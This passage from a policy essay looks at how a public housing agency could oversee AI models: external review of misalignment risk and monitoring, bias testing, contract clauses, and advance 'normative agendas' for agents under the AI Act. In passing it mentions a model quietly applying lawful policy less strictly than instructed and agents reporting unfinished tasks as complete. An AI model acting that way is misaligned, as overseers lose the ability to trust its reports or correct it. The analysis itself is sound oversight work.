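Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version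 also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded from that version.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers evaluate such models professionally and had a fuller document than any customer receives. They still could not confirm what the models pursue, so a benefits agency should not expect to do so by reading a vendor's brochure.

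Evaluators' access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, that a METR team was starting to get access like an employee's. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, but evaluators can examine that information and publish reasoned conclusions.

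The first results show that much of the evidence may still stay private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a high level of access, and the evaluators could publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help rival developers. The assessment concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not any model's aims. A minister who wanted to rely on a similar report about a model's aims would have to trust METR's judgment of evidence the minister could not see.

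METR was also evaluating catastrophic risk, whereas a tenant might ask whether the model is slightly harsher on people with several employers. That tendency would not cause a catastrophe, so METR might never look for it. The housing agency would have to check for it itself.

The agency could test the model fairly cheaply with invented claims, just as it could test its caseworkers. Suppose it writes 200 files with an overpayment and 200 with an underpayment of the same size, and the model finds 180 of the first and 90 of the second. The agency then adds "Look as hard for underpayments as for overpayments" to its instructions. If the model now finds 170 underpayments, the fault was in the instructions and the agency has repaired it. If the figure stays near 90, the cause is probably in a layer the agency does not control, or underpayments are harder to see in the documents.

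This test looks for what philosophers call *tracking*. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. If the new sentence doesn't change the model's output, the model does not track the minister's promise, however prominently the promise appears in the prompt.

### What a buyer can put in a contract

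An agency has more influence over the upper layers before it signs a contract than after, because it can still walk away. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that public buyers waste this influence by letting the supplier decide how officials will work with the AI and by never turning principles such as human oversight into enforceable terms. Abbasi and colleagues recommend turning each principle into a requirement and each requirement into a clause. Some clauses would set a minimum, others would earn a bidder extra points, and others would specify a test the system must pass before the agency accepts it.

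Their example is a case-handling system that lets an official override any AI recommendation and logs both the recommendation and the final decision. They also recommend clauses on explanations, training and workload. The most useful clauses for controlling a system's objective are those that cover changes to the model. A vendor may replace the model behind a product several times during a contract, and the new model may treat the same claim differently. The buyer can require notice of changes in behaviour, approval before a model update, and stable behaviour in critical functions.

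The housing agency could build on this as follows. The first row goes beyond Abbasi and colleagues' requirements, which mostly concern how people interact with the system and leave its purpose to the buyer.

| Problem | Clause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's prompt may contain an aim the minister never approved | The supplier discloses the whole system prompt and every change to it | An official compares the text with the policy goal |
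| An update may shift the model's priorities | No new model version without the agency's approval | The supplier runs the 400 invented claims on the new version first |
| Nobody can reconstruct why a payment stopped | The system logs the model version, instructions, recommendation and decision | An auditor reconstructs 20 closed cases |

Abbasi and colleagues derived their scheme from earlier research and did not test it on real tenders. Its weak point is probably the agency's lack of bargaining power. A single housing agency is a tiny customer of a company that sells the same model to everybody, and the supplier between them can't promise anything the vendor won't provide. If the vendor retires the old version of the model, the agency can refuse the new one only by switching the system off. Several agencies buying together could ask for more. An agency might also prefer a model it can run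 on its own computers, since nobody could then replace it without the agency's knowledge, though the developer would still have trained it.

### When a government and a vendor disagree

A contract also cannot settle whether a minister's policy or the vendor's rules should prevail when they conflict. Suppose parliament lawfully tells the housing agency to recover old overpayments first, but the model keeps recommending leniency because its training favours people in hardship. The minister can fairly object that nobody elected the vendor, and that the model is departing from the policy in every office at once.

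Suppose the minister wants the model to scrutinize tenants with foreign names more closely, and it refuses because the vendor's rules forbid discrimination. Most people would welcome the refusal, but it is an unreliable safeguard because the vendor could drop the rule next month and the tenants could do nothing about it. Courts and equality bodies should be the ones to stop an unlawful instruction, but they can do so only if they learn of it. An open refusal is therefore much better than a quiet departure from instructions. The agency can respond to an open refusal by consulting its lawyers, raising the matter with the vendor or turning to another supplier, but it may never notice that a model is applying its lawful policy less strictly than instructed.

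The tenants have even less influence over the vendor than the minister does. Participants in the food charity experiment could set the priorities of the system that allocated donations, but tenants cannot vote on how a model is trained. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, whom Baum and colleagues cite, argue that because reasonable people disagree about values, the principles for an AI system should come from a fair process and be possible to justify publicly.

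Public input into a vendor's rules would be a step in that direction. But a worldwide vendor would find it hard to decide which public should have a say, and a general principle such as "be fair to people on low incomes" would not settle the housing agency's choice between overpayments and underpayments. Tenants would have more effect on the agency's own instructions, which they could complain about to an elected government.

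### Why approving each step does not work for agents

So far the model has made a recommendation and a caseworker has made the decision. An *agent* does more of the work itself. It might write to the cleaner for payslips, compare them with tax records, send a reminder, book a home visit and close the file.

Requiring approval for each of these steps would defeat the purpose. If an agent takes 12 steps on each of 500 claims a day, and an official needs 30 seconds to approve a step, the approvals take 50 hours a day. That is full-time work for more than six people, who would soon be approving steps without reading them. Reviewing monthly totals takes less time, but tenants may have missed the rent by the time the review happens.

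Baum and colleagues add a more serious objection: an agent's decisions can each be right and still add up to a wrong result. In their example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a slot that is already full. Over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice, although supervising students is one of her main duties. She could not have seen this pattern from any single refusal. Similarly, the housing agent might close any file after ten days without a reply, a sensible rule that would mostly affect people who work unpredictable shifts.

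An action can be judged against reasons close to it or against more distant ones. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A person who approves an agent's steps one at a time checks them against the close reasons. An objective is a more distant reason, so somebody has to give it to the agent before the agent begins.

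### Setting the terms in advance

The newer proposal works out what the anticipatory mode in Baum and Laux's taxonomy would require. The person responsible for the agent, the *principal*, sets its limits in a written "normative agenda" and revises this after reading records of what the agent did. An agenda has four kinds of content, which for the housing agency might look like this:

- **Purposes:** find out whether each tenant receives the right amount, and treat an underpayment as seriously as an overpayment.
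- **Limits on authority:** the agent may ask for documents and correct obvious typing errors, but may not stop a payment.
- **Considerations:** a late reply is weak evidence of dishonesty, and losing the rent money does more harm than a delay in recovering a debt.
- **Triggers for calling a human:** the records conflict, the tenant reports hardship, or one group makes up an unusual share of the week's closed files.

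The first item on the agenda is what the housing caseworker had nowhere to question, and regular reading of the records keeps bringing it back for review. Baum and colleagues expect principals to discover priorities they had never put into words, as the research leader does when she sees who has lost their meetings.

For this to work, the system must be able to treat the agenda as reasons that other reasons can outweigh, not merely as fixed rules. People must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda without reading a million log entries. Revisions must also reach the agent quickly and reliably, and one way to check this would be to use the agency's 400 invented claims.

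The proposal assumes a single human principal, and Baum and colleagues say that it does not yet extend to institutions. In a public agency, the principal is nearly always an institution. A caseworker who wrote the purposes would be an unelected official making policy, but a minister who wrote them would not be reading the agent's records day to day. One workable arrangement, though nobody has tested it, might be for the minister to sign the purposes, managers to set the limits and triggers, and an audit team to report to the minister what it finds in the records.

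Baum and colleagues would hold the principal answerable for harm within the principal's responsibilities, even if the principal was not at fault. The principal would owe an explanation and be blamed only if it was inadequate. The provider may also owe an explanation if the technology failed to carry out a sound agenda, and neither becomes less answerable by blaming the other. This could spare caseworkers from taking the blame for systems they never chose, provided the agency names as principal someone who can change the agenda. If it names a caseworker who must follow purposes set by others, the arrangement will be worse than an override button, because the caseworker will have to answer for the whole policy.

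Baum and colleagues accept that readable records don't give affected people the standing or the resources they need to object. They also acknowledge that an organisation could produce agendas and inspection reports for show.

### Would it satisfy Article 14?

Baum and colleagues argue that their proposal is compatible with the AI Act's rule on human oversight, and match its parts to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4). The best match is (a), the ability to understand the system and watch for unexpected performance, since in an agent this often becomes visible only across many actions. The "stop" function in (e) is also straightforward, as long as halting an agent does not leave hundreds of tenants with half-finished files.

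The agenda matches (c), interpreting the output correctly, less closely. A clear agenda tells an official what the agent was supposed to weigh, but they may still misread what it did. The ability in (d), to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", is the hardest to provide in advance. Rewriting the agenda protects future tenants but does not return the cleaner's rent. To provide (d), the agency needs the older kind of oversight, in which a person decides before any step that would be hard to undo. Baum and colleagues agree that the two kinds of oversight belong together. The triggers in the agenda determine when a human decision is required.

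They match nothing to (b), awareness of automation bias. This is a significant gap because the principal will often read reasons and summaries that the agent wrote about its own work. A fluent account of why 300 files were closed is easy to believe. The agency could reduce this risk by having someone check a random sample of the original files before reading the agent's account of them.

Whose job this would be is also unsettled, since Article 14 mainly binds providers and the agenda would come from the deployer. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a "substantial modification" that turns the deployer into a provider. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach suits agents at all, because the approach predates their widespread use and agents are meant to work largely without people. Many agents will not count as high-risk under the Act, though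 the housing agency's probably would.

Baum and colleagues do not think current agents meet their conditions. They cite a study from early 2026 that recorded eleven kinds of failure in working agents, including some agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it, organisations should wait to deploy them. Meanwhile, the housing agency could let an agent collect payslips and draft letters, and have a caseworker decide whether to stop anyone's rent money.
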